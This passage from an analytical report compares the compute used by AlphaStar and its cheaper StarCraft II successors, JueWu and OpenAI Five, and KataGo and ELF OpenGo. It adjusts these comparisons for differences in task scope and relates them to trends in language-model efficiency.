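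The processing delays are fairly similar, but the StarCraft II programs also set in advance when they will next observe the game. This wait averaged 370 milliseconds for the October AlphaStar and 420 for SCC but could last for seconds, so both programs sometimes reacted late to unexpected events.

SCC's 400 actions a minute are about twice the October AlphaStar's average with Terran. More actions let a player control more units in a fight, and DeepMind capped AlphaStar at 22 actions in five seconds to prevent an inhuman advantage. But the number of actions is an imprecise measure of skill. TLO averaged 678 a minute in the January match, largely because of rapid-fire keys, and still lost. In one of DeepMind's scaled-down experiments, both tighter and looser caps made agents weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suspect that agents with a looser cap focused more on refining their control of units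 and less on learning strategies. JueWu's speed is the easiest to defend because it almost exactly matches the top human players' average of 80.3 actions a minute.

Limits on races and heroes reduce what the program has to learn, but they can also handicap people. TLO couldn't use the race he played professionally, and teams facing OpenAI Five had to do without 100 heroes, some of which they had probably practised for years. A limit on maps gives the program fewer layouts to learn, although human professionals also know the common tournament maps well.

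The conditions for repeated play affect what a result means more than any other item in the table. Someone who meets an anonymous opponent once can't prepare, so AlphaStar's ladder rating measures how well it did against people who mostly didn't know what they were facing. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games don't directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. They had to stop an earlier round of ladder testing when players identified the accounts after 50 games.

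### One race on one map compared with three races on the ladder

SCC, TStarBot-X and ROA-Star each played people in one match-up on one map. AlphaStar's three agents covered nine combinations of own and opposing race, on four maps. The gap is a little smaller per agent, because DeepMind trained a separate network for each race. AlphaStar's Terran network had to handle three opposing races, while SCC had to handle one.

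Human professionals also specialise in one race, so a program that plays only Terran could still match a professional's range if it could beat Protoss and Zerg opponents as well as Terran ones. No human played a different race from the program's own against SCC, TStarBot-X or ROA-Star.

SCC has the best evidence of skill against different races and on different maps. Its imitation stage included replays of games against Protoss and Zerg, and on other maps, but its league games were all Terran against Terran on Triton. Even so, the final agent won nearly every game against built-in bots of all three races on three maps.

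These games can't show how strong SCC was in the other match-ups, because the bots are too weak. AlphaStar's imitation-trained Protoss agent won 96 percent of its games against the strongest non-cheating bot, but its ladder rating was only 3,607 MMR, more than 2,600 points below AlphaStar Final's Protoss rating. Players of very different strength can therefore score almost perfectly against that bot. The hardest built-in bot, which has extra vision and resources, is a tougher test, but it doesn't look for weaknesses in an opponent's play or invent new plans. A human Protoss player could try attacks that SCC had never faced in its league, where every opponent was Terran.

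AlphaStar's ratings suggest that success with one race may not carry over to another. DeepMind used the same method and hardware for all three races, yet the Protoss agent's rating was 440 points higher than the Zerg agent's. In Blizzard's model, a player with that lead would win about 78 percent of games. A team that trains an agent for only one race could happen to pick an unusually easy or hard one. Wang and colleagues consider Terran one of the harder races for AI.

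SCC came close to reproducing the January demonstration. It faced much the same task as the January version of AlphaStar, and both programs beat two professionals without losing a game. The evidence for SCC is weaker, though, because it won four games and AlphaStar won ten. None of the programs built for a single match-up reproduced the three-race ladder result, however well they played that match-up.

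Testing SCC against a few dozen Protoss and Zerg Grandmasters, on maps it hadn't trained on, would have answered much of this question without any new training. If SCC had kept winning, that would have suggested that a single-race league can reach most of AlphaStar's range for that race with remarkably little compute. Heavy losses would have meant that much of the apparent saving in compute came from leaving out the other two races as opponents.

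### Honor of Kings in place of Dota 2

Whether JueWu matched OpenAI Five depends on what counts as the same capability. Both systems played MOBAs, and JueWu showed that reinforcement learning could produce a team that beat professionals at one. In some ways it also played a fuller version of its game than OpenAI Five did. It could use 40 percent of the heroes, compared with 15 percent for OpenAI Five, and Tencent did not restrict items during a match.

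Beating professionals shows how a program compares with the people who play a particular game, and the skill needed to beat them may be greater in one game than in another. Honor of Kings is simpler than Dota 2, and its matches are shorter, so a program has fewer steps to plan over. The two games also have different players, and no team has played both JueWu and OpenAI Five under comparable conditions. JueWu's 40 wins in 42 games are stronger evidence of reliability than OpenAI Five's eight wins in eight, but they don't show that JueWu could have learned Dota 2 with the same amount of computation.

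Honor of Kings can therefore stand in for Dota 2 as a test of whether a method can train a professional-level team, but not as a measure of how much cheaper it had become to train one for Dota 2, because part of any difference in cost comes from the game. Using Tencent's method to train a Dota 2 team, with OpenAI Five's heroes and rules, would separate the effect of the method from that of the game.

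## How much of the saving came from ideas, and how fast it came

Most of the later programs matched only part of what AlphaStar and OpenAI Five could do, so the raw ratio of costs overstates how much the methods had improved. A later program can be cheaper for five main reasons:

- Smaller task: the program learns fewer races or maps, or a simpler game.
- Inherited knowledge: its designers already know that the goal is reachable and which methods reached it.
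- Human data: recorded games replace some of the trial and error.
- Better algorithms and networks: the program learns more from each game or needs less arithmetic for each decision.
- Better use of hardware: the processors are newer, or spend less time waiting for data.

| Source | SCC | TStarBot-X | DI-star | JueWu, 40 heroes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller task | One race, one map, no camera | One race, one map, no camera | One match-up | A simpler game than Dota 2, but more heroes |
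| Inherited knowledge | AlphaStar's main ideas, later its z-statistic | AlphaStar's published design | The designs of AlphaStar and TStarBot-X | PPO and self-play at scale, as in OpenAI Five |
| Human data | 105,034 replays | 309,571 replays | 160,000 replays | Match records, used to choose balanced teams |
| Algorithms and networks | Agent branching, smaller value network | New exploiters, DAPO, smaller network | New exploiter, changes to unit selection | Curriculum, dual-clip PPO, five value estimates |
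| Use of hardware | No measured gain | More frames per GPU after a revision | Newer GPUs | No measured gain |

Human data explains little of the saving in StarCraft II. All of these programs would probably have been unaffordable without replays, but AlphaStar used more replays than any of its successors. Human data also doesn't explain why JueWu's 40-hero team was cheaper than OpenAI Five, since neither learned by imitation.

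Better use of hardware also explains little of TStarBot-X's saving. Han and colleagues used 34 percent fewer CPUs by grouping requests for actions and sending them to GPUs. But AlphaStar already did this on TPUs, so the technique only reduced Tencent's disadvantage in hardware efficiency.

Knowledge from earlier projects is the hardest source of savings to measure because it mainly reduces the number of experiments a team has to run, and the published totals leave those out. The final run also needs less compute when a team can start with a design and settings that work.

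### Correcting TStarBot-X for its smaller task

TStarBot-X has the most complete published figures, so it allows the best estimate of how much of the saving came from the smaller task. AlphaStar's league trained on frames about 30 times as fast as Tencent's, but for 44 days instead of 57:

30 × 44/57 ≈ 23

AlphaStar's league had four agents for each race, all with the same hardware, so a third of its resources went to each race. The whole league used 23 times as much training experience as TStarBot-X, so by this measure AlphaStar used about 8 times as much for one race.

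Comparing peak hardware capacity gives a much smaller ratio. AlphaStar's 384 TPU devices could perform 420 teraflop/s each, or about 161 petaflop/s together. TStarBot-X's 144 V100s could perform 125 teraflop/s each, or 18 petaflop/s together, so AlphaStar had about 9 times the capacity. The ratio falls to 7 after adjusting for the length of the runs, and to about 2 after also dividing by AlphaStar's three races.

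| AlphaStar's use as a multiple of TStarBot-X's | At any moment | Over the whole run | Per race |
|---|---|---|---|
| New frames | 73 | 56 | 19 |
| Frames used in training, with repeats | 30 | 23 | 8 |
| Peak capacity of GPUs or TPUs | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| CPU cores | 3.8 | 2.9 | 1 |

The per-race ratios run from 1 to 19, mostly because the two laboratories got very different amounts of play from each CPU core. AlphaStar ran about four matches per core, while TStarBot-X needed two cores per match. DeepMind counted physical cores, and Tencent's cloud cores may have been less powerful, but that is unlikely to explain an eightfold difference. Tencent therefore used about as much CPU time on its one race as DeepMind did on each of three, but got far fewer frames.

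The capacity ratio also assumes that the V100s used 16-bit arithmetic. A V100 reaches only 15.7 teraflop/s in 32-bit arithmetic, which would make the ratio about 55 for the whole run and 18 per race. Han and colleagues do not say which precision they used.

The frame ratio, which better measures how efficiently the program learned, is 8 or more. This suggests that good ideas let TStarBot-X learn from less experience. The capacity ratio, which better measures how much equipment a team needed, is about 2 for each race, if the GPUs used 16-bit arithmetic.

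Dividing by three also assumes that training the races together neither helped nor hindered learning. It may have helped, since Han and colleagues suggest that mixing races made AlphaStar's league more diverse. A one-race league might then have needed more than a third of AlphaStar's resources to reach the same skill, in which case the true saving would be larger than 8.

Training agents for all three races may also have made each agent's task harder. An AlphaStar Zerg agent had to practise against Terran and Protoss as well as Zerg, so the league covered nine combinations of own and opposing race. Dividing by nine instead of three would reduce the frame ratio to about 2.5 and the capacity ratio to less than 1, but this is fair only if practice against one race is useless against the others. StarCraft Commander's results against built-in bots of all three races suggest that much of the skill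 carries over.

The correction leaves out AlphaStar's camera and its four maps, and including them would reduce the saving further. It also treats the two programs as equally strong, although TStarBot-X never played a known professional. Some of AlphaStar's training may have given it strength that TStarBot-X lacked. Vinyals and colleagues found that one player created on day 20 was among the hardest to exploit at first, but that newer players completely dominated it five days later. If TStarBot-X was the weaker program, part of the factor of 8 comes from the training that made AlphaStar stronger.

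### StarCraft Commander and DI-star

The correction only partly applies to StarCraft Commander (SCC), because its published figures are for single agents. An agent in AlphaStar's October league learned from about 24 times as many new steps as SCC's longest-trained main agent. Each agent's figure already covers playing only one race, so dividing by the number of races in the league would count that reduction twice. But an AlphaStar agent had to face three races, and it is reasonable to allow for that. If each opposing race took a third of its practice, the ratio falls to about 8.

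The comparison with the January version of AlphaStar needs no such correction because that version's task was much the same as SCC's. Its agents had up to 3.8 times as many years of play as SCC's longest-trained agent. This comparison is the fairest in scope, and the ratio is well below the order of magnitude that Wang and colleagues claim, although they may have saved more computation than experience.

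DI-star's training guide implies about a twentieth as many training steps as AlphaStar, or roughly a seventh as many per race. These ratios can't be used as a corrected saving, because that would require knowing both DI-star's cost and its level of play, and neither is known.

JueWu's saving can't be corrected this way either, because no one knows how much of a Dota 2 player's skill an Honor of Kings player needs. The best evidence for its methods is still Tencent's own test of the curriculum.

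### From a ratio to an annual rate

If the cost of a capability falls by a factor G over m months, the equivalent annual factor is

G^(12/m).

SCC beat two professionals on 21 June 2020, about 17 months after DeepMind (2019) announced the first AlphaStar. A tenfold fall over that time is an annual fall of 10^(12/17), or about 5 times. If SCC's smaller task accounts for a factor of three, the remaining factor of 3.3 is an annual fall of about 2.3 times.

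Both rates are measured from the January announcement, but the claimed tenfold saving is based largely on the hardware of the October version, so October is the right starting point. DeepMind announced that version, which played all three races, on 30 October 2019, less than eight months before SCC's match. Measured from then, a tenfold fall is a rate of about 32-fold a year, or 6-fold after correcting for the smaller task.

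| Comparison | Fall in cost | Months | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCC's claim, from January 2019 | 10 | 17 | 5.1 |
| The same, less a factor of three for scope | 3.3 | 17 | 2.3 |
| SCC's claim, from October 2019 | 10 | 8 | 32 |
| The same, less a factor of three for scope | 3.3 | 8 | 6.1 |
| SCC and the January AlphaStar, years of play | 3.8 | 17 | 2.6 |
| TStarBot-X, training frames per race | 8 | 18 | 4.0 |
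| TStarBot-X, hardware capacity per race | 2.3 | 18 | 1.7 |

For TStarBot-X, the interval is from October 2019 to the revised paper of April 2021. The annual factors in the table range from 1.7 to 32 but cover only two programs. The factor of 2.6 is the most defensible, because the tasks were similar and the starting date is that of the version being compared. However, it measures the annual saving in experience rather than in computation.

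The dates are also a poor measure of how fast ideas develop. Inspir.ai developed SCC around the time of DeepMind's January announcement, so the 17 months include building the software, collecting replays and running the league. A team with twice as many engineers might have finished sooner with the same ideas, which would have made the annual rate look higher.

A one-time saving can't continue at an annual rate either. The second team to build something can skip the first team's failures and choose a smaller task, but the third team can't gain the same advantage. To establish a trend, researchers would need a series of programs that reached the same level in the same version of the game, and StarCraft II has no such series. The problem is most extreme for Rerun, where a fivefold saving within one project turns into an enormous annual figure.

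### KataGo and the cost of learning Go

The board game Go offers a cleaner comparison. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, a program built to make AlphaZero's method more efficient. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, started from random play and learned from games against itself, searching through possible moves before choosing each move. Facebook had reproduced the Go version as ELF OpenGo with 2,000 V100 GPUs running for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. KataGo needed an average of about 27 V100s for 19 days, or 1.4 GPU-years, about a fiftieth as much.

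The task was almost the same for both programs. Each learned Go without human games, on the same model of GPU, though KataGo also learned several rule sets and board sizes. Wu also compared their strength in three 400-game matches on a single V100, each with different settings. KataGo won 239, 246 and 254 games.

He then trained reduced versions of KataGo for about two days each, leaving out some of its techniques. The table shows how much longer each version would need to reach a given rating.

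| Technique removed | Useful mainly in Go? | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Varying the length of search | No | 1.37 |
| Forced exploration, with unhelpful moves removed from the training targets | No | 1.25 |
| Global pooling | No | 1.60 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | No | 1.30 |
| Predicting the score and who owns each point on the board | Yes | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and small optimizations | Yes | 1.55 |

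Varying the length of search resolves a conflict in training two parts of the network. The part that estimates who will win gets only one result per game, so it benefits from short searches, which allow more games. The part that proposes moves learns from the search, and a short search seldom improves on the moves first proposed. KataGo initially examined 600 positions on a quarter of its turns and 100 on the rest, an average of 225 per turn. It learned moves only from the longer searches, while the shorter ones let it finish more games.

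Global pooling gives the network averages and maximum values from across the board, whereas ordinary layers combine information only from nearby points. Training the network to predict who will own each point helps identify which parts of the board it misjudged, which is hard to work out from a loss alone. Wu suggests that predicting the parts of a result should help in other problems too. Tencent's separate estimates for gold, kills, turrets and victory in Honor of Kings use a similar principle.

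The four general techniques multiply to a factor of 3.6 and the two Go-specific ones to 2.6, for a total of about 9.1. Multiplying assumes the techniques work independently, which Wu didn't test. He suspects 9.1 is too low, because several techniques were becoming more useful when the two-day runs ended.

This leaves a factor of about 5.5 to explain. Wu attributes some of it to infrastructure and implementation. Another likely cause is that KataGo started with a small network and enlarged it in three steps. Wu's formula takes the computation per position to be proportional to the number of blocks times the square of the number of channels, which means the smallest network needed 1/24 as much as the largest. At the same rate of computation, evaluating the same number of positions with the largest network throughout would have taken about 51 days instead of 19, a factor of 2.7. But that probably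 overstates the saving from starting small, since a large network may learn more from each game.

Fixing mistakes also saved a lot of computation. According to *Updates and a New Run*, a post from Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu works, KataGo's 19-day run overtook its earlier one-week run in little more than three days, on slightly less hardware. The changes were major bug fixes and minor optimizations. The computation needed to match the earlier run had therefore more than halved within months, with no major new learning method. Any comparison of StarCraft II programs could include such savings, because the first version of a complicated system often contains undiscovered errors.

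The Go results therefore suggest a larger role for ideas than the StarCraft II comparisons alone do. With better methods, learning the same game without human data took at least several times less compute. However, ELF OpenGo was a reproduction, so it is a convenient baseline but may not have been an efficient one. Its paper and KataGo's both date from 2019, so their publication dates can't give a meaningful annual rate.

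The factor of 50 does not necessarily apply to other games either. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes KataGo as the closest practical precedent for its work, but says that the best way to divide computation depends on the game. Finishing more games helps in Go because the games are long and each supplies only one result. In chess, it may be better to search more positions.

Better methods let KataGo's developers match ELF OpenGo with much less computation, but the developers then used far more to surpass it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) gives 513 V100 GPU-days for the original result and more than 15,000 for later, stronger networks. The later total is about 41 GPU-years, more than half of what ELF OpenGo used.

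### Language models and developers with less computation

Estimates for language models come from many systems over several years, so they depend less on any one pair of programs. Barnett cites a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a tenfold saving takes about 25 months. The like-for-like rate of 2.6 for SCC is close to that factor of three, but one pair of programs can't confirm a trend, and the two figures measure different things.

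Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, examines in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) whether a language-model developer can keep up with rivals that have ten times its computation. It considers three ways: inventing better methods, copying published or leaked ones, and training on the outputs of a rival's model.

Some AI systems have been copied quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. Epoch AI estimates that one of these models, DeepSeek-R1, took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and speculatively puts o1 at 4 × 10^25. A tenfold saving within six months would be equivalent to a hundredfold saving per year, but this again reflects copying more than steady progress.

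Even so, Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold disadvantage. Large developers can also copy small ones, and they keep improving while a copy is in training. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies with much less computation than the leaders, still use more of it for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that developers need to find out which details work even when the ideas are published.

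Training on a stronger model's outputs probably saves more, perhaps cutting computation severalfold. Olmo 3, for instance, beat the best other open models of its size with a sixth as much training text. Epoch AI treats that sixfold reduction as an upper limit on what this technique contributed, because other changes also helped. The StarCraft II teams couldn't use the technique because DeepMind had not released AlphaStar's trained networks, so their programs imitated human players instead.

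SCC and TStarBot-X are consistent with Epoch AI's conclusion, even though both teams got close to AlphaStar with roughly a tenth of the resources or less. They matched only a narrow part of what AlphaStar could do, and Epoch AI expects much larger savings when a developer needs only specific, narrow capabilities. AlphaStar also did not improve after October 2019, so a StarCraft II team could take two years to reach its level, while the leading language models keep improving during the two years a developer spends trying to match them.

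### Why reaching a known result is easier

The first team to attempt a result doesn't know whether its approach will work. Vinyals and colleagues note that, before AlphaStar, no StarCraft program had beaten even a strong casual player under comparable conditions. Tencent's earlier StarCraft II programs relied on hand-written rules or large, predefined actions. After AlphaStar, a manager deciding whether to reserve 144 GPUs for two months knew that imitation and league training could bring a neural network to professional level.

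A published design also saves a team from exploring dead ends. Before DeepMind released the details of AlphaStar's network, Han and colleagues tried several of their own designs. One decided separately whether to select each unit, which was fast but often left out units that should have joined the group. To avoid comparing every unit with every other, another used layers that combine information from nearby parts of the map. That agent tended to move clusters of neighbouring units and rarely controlled one or two precisely. Han and colleagues eventually chose a smaller version of AlphaStar's network. The *Nature* article came with pseudocode, settings and a detailed description of the network, and its tests of single components showed other teams what to build first.

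A later team can also stop training as soon as its program beats a suitable opponent, which makes its final run cheaper even if it uses the same method. DeepMind had no earlier professional-level program to aim for, and its 44-day run may have been longer than necessary for any particular level of play.

SCC is an intermediate case because its team began without the full details of DeepMind's design. They succeeded, so a general outline and the proof that professional-level play was possible were already a great help.

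### The case for ideas and the case for the first run

One view is that large training runs are a crude way to get results that better ideas soon make possible with much less computation. KataGo is the best evidence for this, because six techniques reduced the computation it needed by a measured factor of about 9. ROA-Star beat a copy of AlphaStar's method on equal hardware, and Tencent's curriculum trained a 40-hero team, while the older approach fell far short even with more computation. AlphaStar's league settled on a few early attacks when run at Tencent's scale, and new techniques made it stronger. Using a small task would not by itself have produced any of these gains.

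Developing the ideas may not take much computation either. Barnett examined 36 innovations that contributed to two open language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed with no more computation than was used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or with only eight H100 GPUs. Nine needed almost no training computation because they carried out the same mathematics more efficiently. The transformer, which AlphaStar uses to compare units, came from a project that trained all its models on one machine with eight GPUs. AlphaStar's league used about 5,000 times as much computation as that whole project.

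DeepMind's reduced experiments typically used less than 1 percent of the steps in the full league, but still showed that human data, exploiters and a mixture of opponents all helped. A smaller laboratory could have run such tests and, in principle, found much of the design without the 44-day run.

The opposing view is that the cheap programs were possible because someone had already paid for an expensive one. Wu writes in his Jane Street post, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, that AlphaGo and AlphaZero motivated his project. SCC, TStarBot-X and DI-star all took their basic design from AlphaStar, and OpenAI's difficulties with 25 heroes encouraged Tencent to develop its curriculum. No team in this group reached professional level cheaply first and was then copied by a larger laboratory.

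An idea's effect in a small test can also differ from its effect in a large run. Global pooling had little effect early in KataGo's training and a large one later. Tencent's curriculum looked only moderately useful with 20 heroes. Barnett acknowledges that confirming an idea at full scale can take much more computation than the paper that introduced it used. In his data, excluding innovations that needed almost no computation, the computation used in innovation experiments grew about 2.5-fold each year. Epoch AI adds that many of the most important advances in language models, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from companies with the most computation.

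The transformer complicates that last argument, because Google had enormous resources but needed only one machine for the experiments. A rich company can attract good researchers and let them work on uncertain ideas, even when those ideas take little computation to test, so its success doesn't prove that it needed a lot of computation.

The main disagreement between the two views is whether other teams would have trusted AlphaStar's design without the large run. DeepMind's small experiments suggest that researchers could have found many of its parts with little compute. But small experiments could not have shown that the parts would keep working together until the program beat professionals, and without that evidence few laboratories would have committed a large cluster for two months. The large run was probably more important as proof that the design worked than as a source of individual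 ideas. Later programs' training costs do not include that proof, but it spared their developers a risk that DeepMind had to take.
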